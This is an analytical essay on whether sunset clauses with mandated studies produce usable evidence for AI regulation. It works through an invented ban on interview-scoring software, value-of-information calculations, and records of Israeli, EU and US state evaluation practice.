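# Sunset clauses with mandated studies: do they produce evidence for AI rules?

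## What a sunset clause with a mandated study is

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A mandated study is an evaluation or report that the law itself orders, usually with a named author and a due date. Legislatures sometimes combine the two when they have to decide about a technology before anyone knows much about its effects. They ban or allow it for a few years, order a study of what happens, and plan to decide again after seeing the findings. Artificial intelligence (AI) is an obvious candidate because it changes faster than most legislatures can write rules for it. Lawmakers have already tried this design on surveillance, drugs and earlier technologies, so there is a record to judge it by.

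### An example statute

A short invented statute shows how the parts fit together.

> 1. No employer may use software that scores an applicant's face or voice in a job interview.
> 2. Section 1 expires on 31 December 2030.
> 3. The State Auditor shall study how such software affects the accuracy and fairness of hiring, and shall report to the legislature by 30 June 2030.
> 4. The Auditor may demand records from employers and software vendors, and may license up to ten employers to use the software for the study.

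Section 1 is an ordinary prohibition. On its own it would stand until the legislature repealed it.

Section 2 is the sunset clause. It needs no wording about renewal, because a legislature can always pass the same ban again. The clause changes the default at expiry, which is the legal position if the legislature does nothing. Here, employers may use the software again from 1 January 2031 without a vote or a debate. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in this default. The difference still matters a great deal, because passing anything through a legislature takes so much effort.

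Section 3 orders the mandated study and sets its question, its due date and the study body, meaning whoever carries out the work. A study body can be an agency, an auditor, a commission, a contractor or an independent reviewer. The six months between the report and the expiry date give legislators time to read the findings, hold hearings, and draft and pass a bill. A report due on 31 December would comply with the law but come too late to use. Section 2 does not depend on section 3, so the ban ends on the same day whether the Auditor finds that the software discriminates, finds that it is harmless, or never reports.

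Section 4 deals with data. The ten licences allow some use of the otherwise banned software so that the Auditor can study it, and the power to demand records lets the Auditor get information that employers would otherwise withhold.

### Four forms, and who gains from inaction

The invented statute is a temporary ban. It ends on a date or event, after which the technology becomes lawful again if nobody acts. This favours the people who want to sell or use the technology, because they only have to block a vote to extend the ban. The 1994 US ban on certain assault weapons took this form and ran for ten years. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, note that it directed the Attorney General to identify its effect on violent and drug trafficking crime. Members of Congress proposed making the ban permanent, but it lapsed in 2004.

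A temporary permission reverses this. It authorises a practice until a set date, after which the practice becomes unlawful again, so opponents gain from inaction and the agency or firm that relies on the practice has to find a majority to renew it. The best-known American case is the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. When those powers neared expiry in late 2005, Congress first extended them by three months and then, in March 2006, renewed most of them. A short extension like this lets a legislature prevent a permission from expiring before it has decided whether to renew it for longer.

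A pause on rules, also called a learning period, bars regulators or states from regulating a technology for a fixed time. Gersen mentions a 1998 federal law that stopped US states from taxing internet access fees. Congress kept extending it, and by 2003 a senator was calling it a "supposedly temporary law". If the legislature does nothing when a pause ends, the states or regulators get their powers back, which helps those who want regulation. But the states or regulators still have to adopt rules of their own, and until they do, the industry stays as free as it was during the pause.

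In the fourth form, study-triggered expiry, the ban ends when the study body delivers its study, not on a fixed date. Delay prolongs the ban, which favours its supporters, and whoever controls the study body's budget and timetable effectively controls how long the ban lasts. The Don't Ask, Don't Tell Repeal Act of 2010 came close to this form by making repeal of the US military's policy on gay service members conditional on a review by the Department of Defense.

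Underhill and Ayres describe a related form, the conditional sunset clause, in which the law's fate depends on what the study finds, not just on whether it is delivered. For example, the law might lapse unless an evaluation shows that it worked. The drafter must decide whether the legislature still has to vote to renew the law after a good result, or whether the law then stays in force automatically, which changes the default at expiry from lapse to continuation. Legislatures have rarely used conditional sunsets so far.

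### The sunset laws of the 1970s

Laws have long had time limits, and compulsory evaluation was added in the 1970s. According to Gersen, by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures in America had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws. Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's two-year limit on military appropriations by arguing that it would make Congress repeatedly debate the need for an army in front of the voters.

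Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the local chapter of Common Cause, a public interest group. In *Federal Sunset Proposals*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, McMurtry (2002) identifies two components of such laws, the threat of termination, which forces action, and a framework for reviewing past performance. The laws targeted government agencies, many of them licensing boards, rather than technologies. They put whole groups of agencies on a review cycle, so the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes these general sunset laws from a specific sunset provision inside a single statute. A cycle typically runs from four to twelve years, and legislative staff or state auditors usually conduct the reviews (Mercatus Center, 2015).

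Sunset laws spread very fast, reaching thirty-six states by 1982, but twelve of those states had stopped using them by 1990. McMurtry lists the reasons given in a survey of the states: reviews took money and time, lobbying was heavy, there were fewer terminations than people had hoped for, and citizens showed little interest. The survey also reported that states had closed about 325 agencies and boards under these laws by January 1989. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, highlights the survey's finding that all the states that stopped using their laws, except Illinois, had legislatures too weak for the intensive reviews required. Part-time legislators with few professional staff could not get through the work. Some states kept one component and dropped the other. Wyoming, for example, has a programme of evaluations that grew out of its sunset law but no longer schedules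 any expiry, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation* (2023).

A federal version, Senator Edmund Muskie's Sunset Act of 1977, would have made Congress evaluate almost every federal programme on a fixed schedule and stopped funding for any it did not reauthorise. DeLeon (1977) examined the bill's feasibility and likely problems in *The sun also sets*, a RAND Corporation paper, and proposed changes. The Heritage Foundation's *Sunset Proposals* (1977) recounts that the Senate Rules Committee, looking at Muskie's earlier bill, complained that nobody had an exact count of the programmes to be reviewed and that many had no definite objectives to measure them against. Finance Committee staff argued that committees would write their reviews as advocates, since a programme's survival might depend on how convincing a case the review made. Most of these objections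 concerned the studies rather than the expiry dates. The Senate passed a revised bill in 1978 by 87 votes to 1, but it never became law.

### The later theory

Gersen's case for temporary law is largely that a legislature that votes twice can use what it learned in between. That information makes it more likely to end up with the right policy when the first decision was a guess. People tend to overestimate a new risk just after a vivid event, and a time limit lets legislators respond to public alarm without committing the country for decades. A firm that misleads legislators about its product while lobbying will also face the same people when the law is up for renewal, and they can punish it then.

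Gersen cautions that better information later may not help much if legislators pay little attention to temporary bills because they are temporary. Where the first decision was probably correct, a sunset clause requires a second round of lawmaking and gives opponents another chance to challenge the law, with little gained in return. The value of waiting for information therefore depends on how uncertain the legislature was at the start. Kysar (2011) is more sceptical, arguing that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The two positions are closer than they look, because time alone does not produce evidence and Gersen's argument does not guarantee that anybody will collect it. The mandated study is meant to provide that evidence.

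Ranchordás (2015) applied the argument to innovation. When regulators cannot make informed predictions about a new product, she argued, they should consider temporary rules that they test and review systematically. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) examines what a proper test requires. It defines an experimental legal regime as one that is temporary, covers a limited area or subject, and is meant to test a new policy or legal solution. In her example, a government raises the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on certain motorways for a set period, then compares traffic flow and air quality with motorways that kept the old limit. The authorising law should state the objectives, duration and evaluation criteria in advance. She reports that in practice such experiments are often politicised, ended early or poorly evaluated, and that a badly designed one can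 make a political choice falsely appear objective.

By that standard, the invented interview statute is a rather poor experiment. It covers the whole state at once, so the Auditor can compare employers under the ban only with ten licensed employers, who may not resemble the rest. The statute also doesn't specify what result would justify renewing the ban.

### Sunsets that have nothing to do with learning

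Many sunset clauses serve purposes other than producing evidence. Some reduce a law's projected cost. The US tax cuts of 2017 were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years, and Underhill and Ayres cite an estimate of $2.2 trillion without the expiry dates. Other sunset clauses give legislators leverage, because an interest group that fears losing a favourable law will make concessions to keep it.

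Scholars most often say that legislators add sunset clauses to win votes. A sunset clause is meant to limit how long a bill's opponents bear any harm and to give them another chance to fight it. Gersen's arithmetic shows roughly how large this concession is. If a law is worth *v* per year to its supporters, and they discount each further year by a factor δ, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ) to them. With δ at 0.9, that comes to 10*v*, while the same law limited to five years is worth about 4.1*v*. The same calculation applies to harms, so opponents have less than half as much at stake, provided they believe that the law will really end.

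There is some evidence that the concession works in Congress. Underhill and Ayres report a study by the economists Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 randomly sampled bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. Of the bills with a time limit, 13% became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. But bills with time limits may differ from permanent ones in many other ways, and the passage rates don't show whose minds a sunset changes.

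Underhill and Ayres therefore ran an experiment in autumn 2019, in which they gave each of 1,639 US adults recruited online one proposed law to read. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and it came in a liberal, neutral or conservative version. For overdoses, the liberal law legalised supervised injection sites, the neutral one trained people who respond to overdoses, and the conservative one raised penalties for drug possession. The researchers also varied the sunset clause at random. A third of the texts had none. In another third, the law expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, and in the rest it expired after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Participants rated their support on a seven-point scale.

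Sunset clauses did not raise support overall. They raised support for conservative laws, particularly among liberals, but did not make conservatives more supportive of liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, a willingness to compromise that the other side does not return. The version that depended on proof of effectiveness did no better than the plain expiry date, which is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that a promise of evidence will itself win votes.

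The result calls for caution because the participants were not legislators, liberals outnumbered conservatives by 52% to 34%, and the study lacked the statistical power for firm conclusions about either group alone. Both policy goals were also fairly liberal. More importantly for mandated studies, every version of every law came with a research study to evaluate it, so the experiment could not measure how adding a study affects support. People who read about a law with either kind of sunset also thought Congress was less likely to keep it if it proved ineffective. They took the expiry date as a sign that somebody would look at the results and act on them.

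### Three tests

Whether that trust is justified depends on three things, and a law can do well on one of them and badly on the others.

A law passes the first test, arrival before expiry, if the study body delivers its final report before the legislature votes on renewal, not merely before the law expires. An interim report, or a review of other people's research in place of the study that the law ordered, is a partial pass at most. If the legislature has to extend the law because the report is late, the law fails the test, however good the report is.

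The second test is whether the law gives the study body both independence and access. Independence means that the body has no stake in the answer. It does not run or sell the technology, or depend on those who do for its budget or appointment. Access means a legal right to the records, systems and people that the question requires, and the freedom to publish what it finds. An agency that evaluates its own surveillance programme may have all the data, but it is not independent because it has a stake in the result. An outside professor may be neutral but cannot do the study without a right to see the files.

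A law passes the third test, follow-through, if the legislature renews, amends or drops it in line with what the study found or recommended. This is the hardest of the three tests to judge because the decision and the study can agree by coincidence. A legislature that always meant to renew will appear to follow a study that recommends renewal, and a ban that lapses because nobody scheduled a vote may happen to match the study's advice. Cases count most when the findings went against what the majority was known to want.

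## When waiting for a study is worth the cost of a ban

Each year of a temporary ban deprives people of the technology's benefits. If the technology would have done no harm, all they get in return is what the legislature learns before it votes again. Decision theorists measure the value of that learning by comparing the outcome of the best choice someone could make today with the outcome of the best choice they could make after seeing the evidence. The expected difference is called the value of information, and it is zero when no possible finding would change the choice.

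### Lawmaking as an option

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Uncertainty makes it more valuable, because the holder can decline to use it if things turn out badly. Some scholars think about legislation in the same way. Passing a law takes effort that can't be recovered if the law proves to be a mistake, so a legislature may do better to wait. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues in which delay is better under four conditions: the effort put into lawmaking can't be recovered, the situation is becoming clearer, the rule will be worth more later, and it would do little good in the short term. Their own model adds a drawback of delay: people stop taking precautions if they expect the rule to arrive after the crisis.

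A temporary ban doesn't quite fit this picture, because the legislature acts immediately and commits the resources for lawmaking up front. It postpones the decision whether to allow the technology, and people forgo the technology's benefits during the ban to keep that decision open.

### The value of a study

Let *q* be the probability that the technology is harmful. Let *H* be the yearly loss from allowing a harmful technology and *B* the yearly loss from banning a harmless one, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Allowing the technology then has an expected cost of *qH* a year, and banning it costs (1 − *q*)*B*. A legislature with no further evidence should pick the cheaper of the two, which leaves it with an expected loss of

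min(*qH*, (1 − *q*)*B*) a year.

A study that revealed the truth would remove this loss completely, but only if it arrives before the vote, settles the question and changes what the legislature does. So its value is

P(arrives) × P(informative) × P(used) × min(*qH*, (1 − *q*)*B*) a year.

P(informative) is the chance that a report answers the question if it arrives in time, and P(used) is the chance that the legislature acts on the report if it arrives in time and answers the question. The first term corresponds to the test of arrival, and P(used) to the test of follow-through. P(informative) depends heavily on independence and access.

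Health economists similarly separate the value of better information from the value of getting people to act on what is already known. According to the review *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, Fenwick and colleagues were the first to weigh one against the other.

### A worked case

Suppose the legislature in the invented interview statute thinks there is a 40% chance that the scoring software is harmful, with *H* at 100 and *B* at 50. The expected loss is 40 a year if it allows the software and 30 if it bans it, so the ban is the better guess. A study certain to arrive, be informative and be used would be worth 30 a year. If each of those three outcomes has a probability of 0.5, all three happen one time in eight, and the study is worth 3.75 a year, or 37.5 over the ten years after expiry.

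All of that value comes from the chance that the software is harmless and the ban can end. If the study found harm, the legislature would keep the ban, as it would have done without the study.

Ten years is a guess about how long the finding stays useful. Vervaart (2024), in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, reports that analysts of medical treatments have used 5 to 15 years, and recommends subtracting from that period the lag between the end of data collection and a change in practice. The figures here also ignore discounting. Applying the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier for Gersen's arithmetic reduces the 37.5 to about 16, because the benefits start only after a four-year ban.

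The study is worth most when *q* is one third, where allowing and banning cost the same. If the legislature is already 95% sure the software is harmless, even a perfect study is worth only 5 a year.

In this example, banning the software while the study runs adds no cost, because the legislature would have banned it anyway. If *q* is 0.2, however, allowing the software costs 20 a year and banning it costs 40. A four-year ban then costs 80 more than allowing the software, while the study is worth only 25 over the following ten years. The legislature should still order the study but allow the software in the meantime, unless a ban would make the evidence much better or the harm is hard to undo.

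### Letting a tenth of the market run

Some harms show up only in use. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that when regulators learn from real-world adoption, faster adoption is generally better because problems surface sooner. A summary of his work, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks over time and find that gradual adoption is best. They and Gans disagree largely about where the evidence comes from. A total ban looks worst on Gans's account because it prevents the use that produces the evidence.

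A measured pilot is a compromise that lets 10% of the market use the software during a four-year ban, under conditions that allow a proper comparison. For the whole market, the expected loss is 30 a year with the ban and 40 without it, so the pilot adds 0.1 × 10 × 4 = 4 in expected loss over the four years. If the pilot raises the chance of an informative study from 0.5 to 0.9, the study's value rises from 37.5 to 67.5, a gain of 30 compared with an added loss of 4.

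The result is fairly sturdy, but it is possible to break it by changing one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of the pilot | Gain in the study's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 30 |
| *H* is 400 instead of 100 | 52 | 30 |
| The pilot covers 80% of the market | 32 | 30 |
| P(informative) rises only to 0.55 | 4 | 3.75 |
| P(used) is 0.05 instead of 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| The finding stays useful for one year | 4 | 3 |

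The pilot is no longer worth running once *H* exceeds about 262. Below that, a pilot is most likely to be wasted if it is run badly or if the legislature has already made up its mind. It would also be wasted if the technology changed fast enough to make the finding obsolete within about sixteen months of expiry.

Some formal work also supports a pilot with a size limit. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that the best policy has two stages. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox (a limited, supervised trial), then uses what it learned to decide whether to release the product or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, find that when a regulator doesn't know what a developer is privately learning, the policy with the best worst-case result lets the developer experiment freely up to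 a hard quota.

### If the study fails and the ban lapses

The calculation so far assumes that the legislature makes the better guess whenever the study fails. A sunset clause can prevent that by making the ban lapse by default. Suppose the interview ban lapses whenever the study is late, uninformative or ignored. With all three probabilities at 0.5, that happens seven times in eight, at a cost of 40 a year. The average cost is then 35 a year, compared with 30 for a permanent ban with no study.

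Even with the pilot, the average is 31. The temporary ban is better only if the study arrives, is informative and gets used more than one time in four, as it would if each step had a probability above about 0.63. When the ban is the better guess, a sunset clause with a weak study can therefore be worse than a permanent ban with no study. If *q* is 0.2, letting the ban lapse is the right default, so a failed study leaves the legislature no worse off than if it had never ordered one.

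### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for a ban gets stronger when permission is effectively permanent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that postponing an irreversible project can be right even when its expected net value is positive. This can also be true of the interview software when *q* is 0.2. If the legislature can never withdraw permission, allowing the software now commits the state to an expected loss of 20 a year for fourteen years, or 280. A four-year ban brings a loss of 160, and the ten years afterwards add an expected 200(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the study arrives, is informative and gets used. The ban therefore has the lower total expected loss when *p* exceeds 0.4. Its total is higher than 280 if *p* is one in eight, but about 22 lower if each of the three probabilities is 0.8.

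Traeger's decision rule gives the same answer and separates two reasons for waiting. The legislature should allow the technology now only if

net present value > simple option value + quasi-option value.

The net present value of allowing the technology now rather than never is 280. The simple option value, which is the legislature's gain from being able to allow the technology later even if it learns nothing, is 200. The quasi-option value, which is what learning adds if the legislature waits, is 200*p*. Only the quasi-option value depends on the study.

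*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how fast to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. Learning comes both from use and from the passage of time. The firm may gain more than society from success, or bear less of the harm. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee is a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns, with the firm free to go as slowly as it likes below the cap. A ban with a pilot is a crude version of this policy, because its cap stays fixed until the ban expires.

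Firms can also make a permission harder to reverse. Bocconi University's account of research on regulatory timing gives the example of companies that integrate their platforms after a merger to make them harder for regulators to separate. A legislature that expects this has more reason to ban first. Vervaart reaches a similar conclusion for medicine, where a health service can fund a treatment while research continues or restrict it to research until the results are in. He favours the restriction when approval would be costly to reverse or would make it harder to collect more data.

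Bans can also do permanent damage, as an example from drug regulation shows. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, propose that a regulator should approve a drug once patients would lose more health by waiting for further research than they would gain from it. In their hypothetical case, 500 patients a year need treatment. The new drug cures 65% of them on current estimates, the standard drug cures 55%, and each cure brings ten years of good health. A further trial would take two years to report. They calculate that its results would save 435.5 years of good health by preventing wrong choices, while the delay would lose 127.4, so the regulator should wait.

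The 127.4 figure is low because it counts a loss of only a tenth of a year per waiting patient for each year of delay. That makes sense if those patients can still take the drug once the trial results are out. If they can't, each of the 900 people who miss out loses the full expected benefit, about 0.88 years of good health after discounting. The total loss from delay is then nearly 800 years, which makes immediate approval far better.

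### Imperfect studies and uneven losses

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Vervaart's formula for the value of an imperfect study averages the value of the best choice given each possible result, then subtracts the value of the best choice without the study. Suppose that in the original interview case, with *q* at 0.4, the study gives the right answer with probability *r* whether or not the software is harmful. Following it costs 70(1 − *r*) a year, against 30 for keeping the ban. At 90% accuracy the study is worth 23 a year, and at 80% it is worth 16. Below about 57% it is worth nothing, because the legislature should keep the ban whatever the study finds. These figures still need multiplying by the chances that the study arrives and gets used.

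Adding up *H* and *B* also hides who bears the harm and who gets the benefits. The pilot's net cost of 4 is 16 in expected harm to people in the pilot minus 12 in benefits to employers and vendors that the ban would have denied them. Job applicants who bear the harm may get none of the benefit. A legislature could reasonably reject a pilot for this reason even if the totals favor it, or insist on consent and compensation. It could also count the vendors' losses at half their value, which would halve the value of the study, since all of that value here comes from ending an unnecessary ban.

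### Precaution

Many supporters of a ban would reject this calculation because they think the possible harm justifies one without any estimate of *q*. How much a study matters to them depends on what they mean by precaution. A Business & Finance article on the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems describes the precautionary principle as a call to slow down and learn more. People who hold that view want the study and can accept a ban that ends if the findings are reassuring.

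Others give harm extra weight. If the legislature counts each unit of harm from the interview software ten times, the loss from allowing it is 400 a year and the loss from banning it is still 30. A perfect study is worth as much as before, but a reassuring result from an imperfect study should end the ban only if the study is right more than 93% of the time. A cautious legislature therefore needs a much better study than a less cautious legislature does, and the kind it can afford may be of no use to it. Krebs and colleagues think drug regulators have often done the opposite. In their second example, the regulator places a higher value on health when it comes from a more uncertain treatment, which removes the case for waiting.

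Finally, some people want the ban whatever a study finds. Someone may think it degrading for a machine to score an applicant's face, even accurately and fairly. For them P(used) is zero, so the study is worth nothing as a guide to the decision, and they should ask for a permanent ban. This position is coherent, but it fits badly with a law that promises to decide on the evidence.

Uncertainty about *q* is a weaker objection, because allowing a technology and banning it both involve an implicit guess about harm. Writing the guess down at least lets opponents dispute it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes from earlier technologies that policymakers must often act under uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may have to decide before the risks are clear, and warns that acting on incomplete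 information can lead to ineffective or harmful interventions.

A ban can also give people time to make the technology safer, even if nobody learns anything about the original risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their 2026 model so that a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate as people build institutions and technical safeguards. Waiting then has a second benefit, which the formula for the value of a study leaves out. If the legislature wants the ban in order to allow time for safeguards, the study should cover whether they are ready as well as how much harm the technology does.

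## How often ordered evaluations are done and used

The three probabilities behind the value of a study are guesses until someone counts what happened to real laws. Researchers have done that for temporary laws in Israel, European Union (EU) legislation and US state sunset reviews. None of them counted temporary bans on a technology, and each measured something slightly different, so it matters what each percentage is out of.

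### Temporary laws in Israel

Israel is a useful case because its parliament, the Knesset, passes many temporary laws. Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, reported the first systematic count in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance* (2018). Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) extended it to June 2018 in a Hebrew article, *The Finest Hour of Temporary Provisions?* They searched the national database of every law since 1949 for titles containing "temporary provision", the label Israeli drafters normally attach to temporary laws. The Knesset passed 23 such laws in its first decade and 165 in the decade that began in 1999, and their share of all new laws rose from about 4% to 12%. The true numbers are a little higher, because a few temporary laws lack the label.

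The pandemic pushed the share of temporary laws up much further. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) reports that 50 of the 74 laws the Knesset passed between the spring and November of 2020 were temporary.

Bar-Siman-Tov also examined 68 temporary laws in depth. Twelve had the stated purpose of trying out a policy and learning from the results. Twenty-seven responded to an emergency or another problem that legislators expected to go away, and ten dealt with a single event, such as a particular election.

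Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit describe a proper evaluation clause as one that sets out the law's aims, the information to collect, who has to collect it and what would count as success. Fifty-nine of the 68 laws, or 87%, had no evaluation clause of any kind. Even among the twelve experimental laws, only half had one. Most of the clauses required little more than a periodic report. A 2011 planning law, for instance, required the prime minister and the interior minister to report to a Knesset committee every four months on progress in implementing it, but did not specify what information to gather or who should analyse it.

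A 2001 law on voluntary national service for men shows what can happen without such a clause. The programme was labelled experimental in the law's title, and the government promised research and monitoring in its notes to the bill, but the law required neither. Three years later the government declared the programme a success and asked for another extension instead of a permanent law. A lawyer for the welfare ministry said the government still wanted to check the cost from time to time. A finance ministry official said the dropout rate was too high and that the only thing tested so far was whether participants were satisfied. The chair of the Knesset committee accused the finance ministry of inventing a new criterion after the fact. His committee agreed to the extension under protest, and the Knesset made the programme permanent two years later.

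The 87% figure covers only what the laws' texts require. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit do not count completed evaluations or claim that the 68 laws are representative of all temporary legislation. Laws may be studied even without an evaluation clause, and evaluations that a law requires may never be done.

### How long the Israeli laws lasted

The Knesset or the government extended 30 of the 68 laws (44%) at least once, and two-thirds of those 30 more than once. By March 2016, only 15 of the 68 were still in force, though five of these had lasted more than ten years. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) presents the fact that most of the laws ended as evidence against the common belief that sunset laws rarely end.

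The laws lasted five years on average, while the initial term, where a law set a clear one, averaged about one year and eight months. The two averages may not cover the same laws, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a law's first expiry date is a poor guide to when it will end. The experimental laws started with longer terms, two and a half years on average.

It was sometimes hard to tell whether a law had expired. The official database listed 23 of the 68 as being in force in March 2016, a second legal database listed 18, and the researchers had to check each law themselves to reach their count of 15. This was partly because 22 of the laws tied their expiry to an event instead of a date. One law on registering public housing was due to lapse once certain buildings were finished, and it was still in force more than fifty years later.

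Only eleven of the 68 laws had rules for extending them. Most of these rules let the government extend the law with very little involvement from the Knesset, sometimes a single vote, and did not require anyone to look at an evaluation first. In Kotler Hadari's article, Bar-Siman-Tov describes cases in which Knesset members first receive the data on the morning of the debate. The article also covers a temporary rule that lets security guards take their work guns home. A minister had been extending it for five years, and a campaigner against it complained that nobody had collected data on its effects.

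### Two Israeli laws that ordered reports

Israel's 1999 ban on human cloning also closely resembles a temporary ban with a mandated study. The Knesset banned cloning for five years to allow time to examine the moral, legal, social and scientific questions it raised. The bill told an expert committee to follow the science, report to the health minister every year, and advise whether to extend, change or drop the ban.

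In December 2003, shortly before the law was due to expire, the chair of the Knesset's science committee said that in her ten months in the post she had known of no public debate on the subject. She complained that legislators had not heard about the experts' discussions. An official from the office of the Commissioner for Future Generations said the deadline was forcing a rushed debate without the necessary information. Later rounds went better. The expert committee discussed stem-cell research at length and reported to the Knesset in 2009, and in 2016 the Knesset widened its definition of cloning to cover newer techniques. The first round suggests that a law should require the report to go to the legislature as well as to a minister.

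The best evaluation clause the article describes is in a 2013 law that regulated the book trade for a three-year trial period. The law set up an advisory committee, required it to report every March on competition, prices, profit margins and the variety of books, and gave officials the power to demand the necessary data. The committee delivered its first report about ten months after the law took effect and warned against drawing conclusions from such a short period.

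The culture minister who took office after that report opposed the law. She appointed a second committee, which recommended finishing the trial with some changes, but she pushed a repeal through the Knesset in 2016. The members debating the repeal received the second committee's conclusions an hour before their meeting, and only because an opposition member had pressed for them. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit criticize the Knesset for stopping the experiment before it could produce an answer, but they take no position on whether the law was good.

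### EU laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a reputation as a leader in evaluating laws after they take effect, so its evaluation rates should be relatively high. *Closing the regulatory cycle* (Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, 2016) tested that reputation by scoring the quality of 216 evaluations of EU regulations and directives that the Commission published between 2000 and 2012, and by separately checking how many major laws it had evaluated. By the end of 2012, the Commission had evaluated 33% of the major laws from 2000 to 2002, according to the summary of the figures in *Ex-post evaluation by the European Commission* (van Voorst, 2015).

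Van Voorst's 2018 dissertation, *Ex-post legislative evaluations in the European Commission*, gives a somewhat higher rate. It finds that 58% of the major laws from 2000 to 2004 never received an evaluation, so 42% did. The two figures cover different sets of laws, and Mastenbroek and colleagues found no clear upward trend in coverage in the later years of their data, so the difference doesn't show that the Commission was improving.

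Many of the 216 evaluations would not have shown a legislature whether the law worked, because only 52% examined its impact on society, meaning its effectiveness, efficiency or side effects. The others dealt with process, such as whether member states had written a directive into national law and were enforcing it. These were usually brief reports to the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. If the 52% also held for the major laws from 2000 to 2002, only about one in six of those laws had had its effects evaluated by the end of 2012.

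The dissertation puts the evaluations' average quality at 5.6 on a nine-point scale. About two-thirds of the evaluations defined the problem clearly and used more than one research method, and 76% made clear recommendations. But only 29% gave enough information for others to repeat the study, and only 15% justified their choice of methods. A legislator would therefore often get clear recommendations without a good way to check them.

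### Whether a review clause helps

The EU research offers some support for writing a duty to evaluate into the law. Mastenbroek and colleagues found that the Commission evaluates mainly when legislation requires it to and seldom on its own initiative. They had expected some reluctance because an evaluation can lead to repeal or to changes the Commission does not want. The dissertation recommends putting evaluation clauses in more EU laws.

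The published summaries of this work give no figure for how much a review clause raises the odds that a law is evaluated. The effect is also hard to isolate, because legislators may add review clauses to the laws they care about most, and the Commission might have evaluated some of those anyway. The Commission also seems to prefer evaluating laws that leave member states a lot of freedom, which suggests that it uses evaluations partly to check whether governments comply.

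National governments in the EU probably do no better. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2022* (2022) finds that member states heavily underuse evaluations of existing laws, despite recent improvements in some countries. Their most common evaluations cover administrative burdens or effects on competition. A government could complete many of these and still know little about whether a banned technology was dangerous.

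### How often the European Parliament used the results

Van Voorst also reports a study by Zwaan and colleagues that tracked 220 evaluations after the Commission published them. The European Parliament had used 34 of them, or 16%, to steer the Commission's behaviour. Political sensitivity explained most of the variation in use. Members were more likely to use an evaluation when the law had been controversial in Parliament.

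This definition of use is fairly narrow. It covers Parliament holding the Commission to account, so a finding that led the Commission to amend a law on its own would not count. It also doesn't measure whether members used the evaluation fairly or changed their minds because of it. Most of these laws would have stayed in force if Parliament had ignored the evaluation, so members had no deadline pushing them to read it.

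The dissertation finds that the Commission's own use of evaluations similarly depends on politics, with evaluations counting for much less in policy fields that are not among its priorities. Controversy and priority are not quite the same, but both findings suggest that an evaluation matters more when somebody powerful already cares about the subject. The dissertation also recommends that evaluations be available in time for the decisions they are supposed to inform, though its summary gives no figure for how many come too late.

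### Sunset reviews in US states

Expiry creates a deadline under the sunset laws of US states. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, gathered the results of 505 reviews in eleven states. Most of the reviews covered licensing boards and other public bodies, and some covered statutes. The years vary by state but all fall between 2005 and 2014. The states eliminated 104 (21%) of the bodies or laws under review.

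Ohio accounts for most of that. It reviewed 274 bodies, many of them small boards and temporary committees, and eliminated 79. Without Ohio the rate falls to 11%. Texas eliminated 14 of 79, while Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware and Arizona eliminated none.

Baugus and Bose's main table doesn't record what the reviewers recommended, so the 21% doesn't establish a rate of follow-through. It would be one only if the reviewers had recommended elimination in exactly those cases. The table also covers only reviews that took place, so it can't show how many scheduled reviews the states skipped or finished late.

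The same paper has a smaller list, which the authors describe as suggestive but not scientific, of the outcomes of 15 reviews. Seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal with no significant changes and two to abolition, while legislators deferred one decision. So the threat of expiry often leads to reform but rarely to closure. The Knee Regulatory Research Center reports that Texas reviewed 13 state entities in its 2024–2025 cycle and that the legislature adopted a substantial share of the recommendations.

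Baugus and Bose first suspected that legislators used the reviews to extract favours from interest groups, but came to think the main purpose was bargaining with the governor. An agency that needs a vote to survive has to heed legislators. Baugus and Bose quote Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, who thought an agency seldom answered a legislator's questions unless its future depended on that legislator's vote. If he is right, expiry can help produce information because the people who hold it have something to lose. A temporary permission gives an agency the same reason to cooperate, while a temporary ban gives the makers of the technology much less reason.

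According to Baugus and Bose, completing a single review and acting on it can take from several hundred to several thousand hours of work.

### Economic effects

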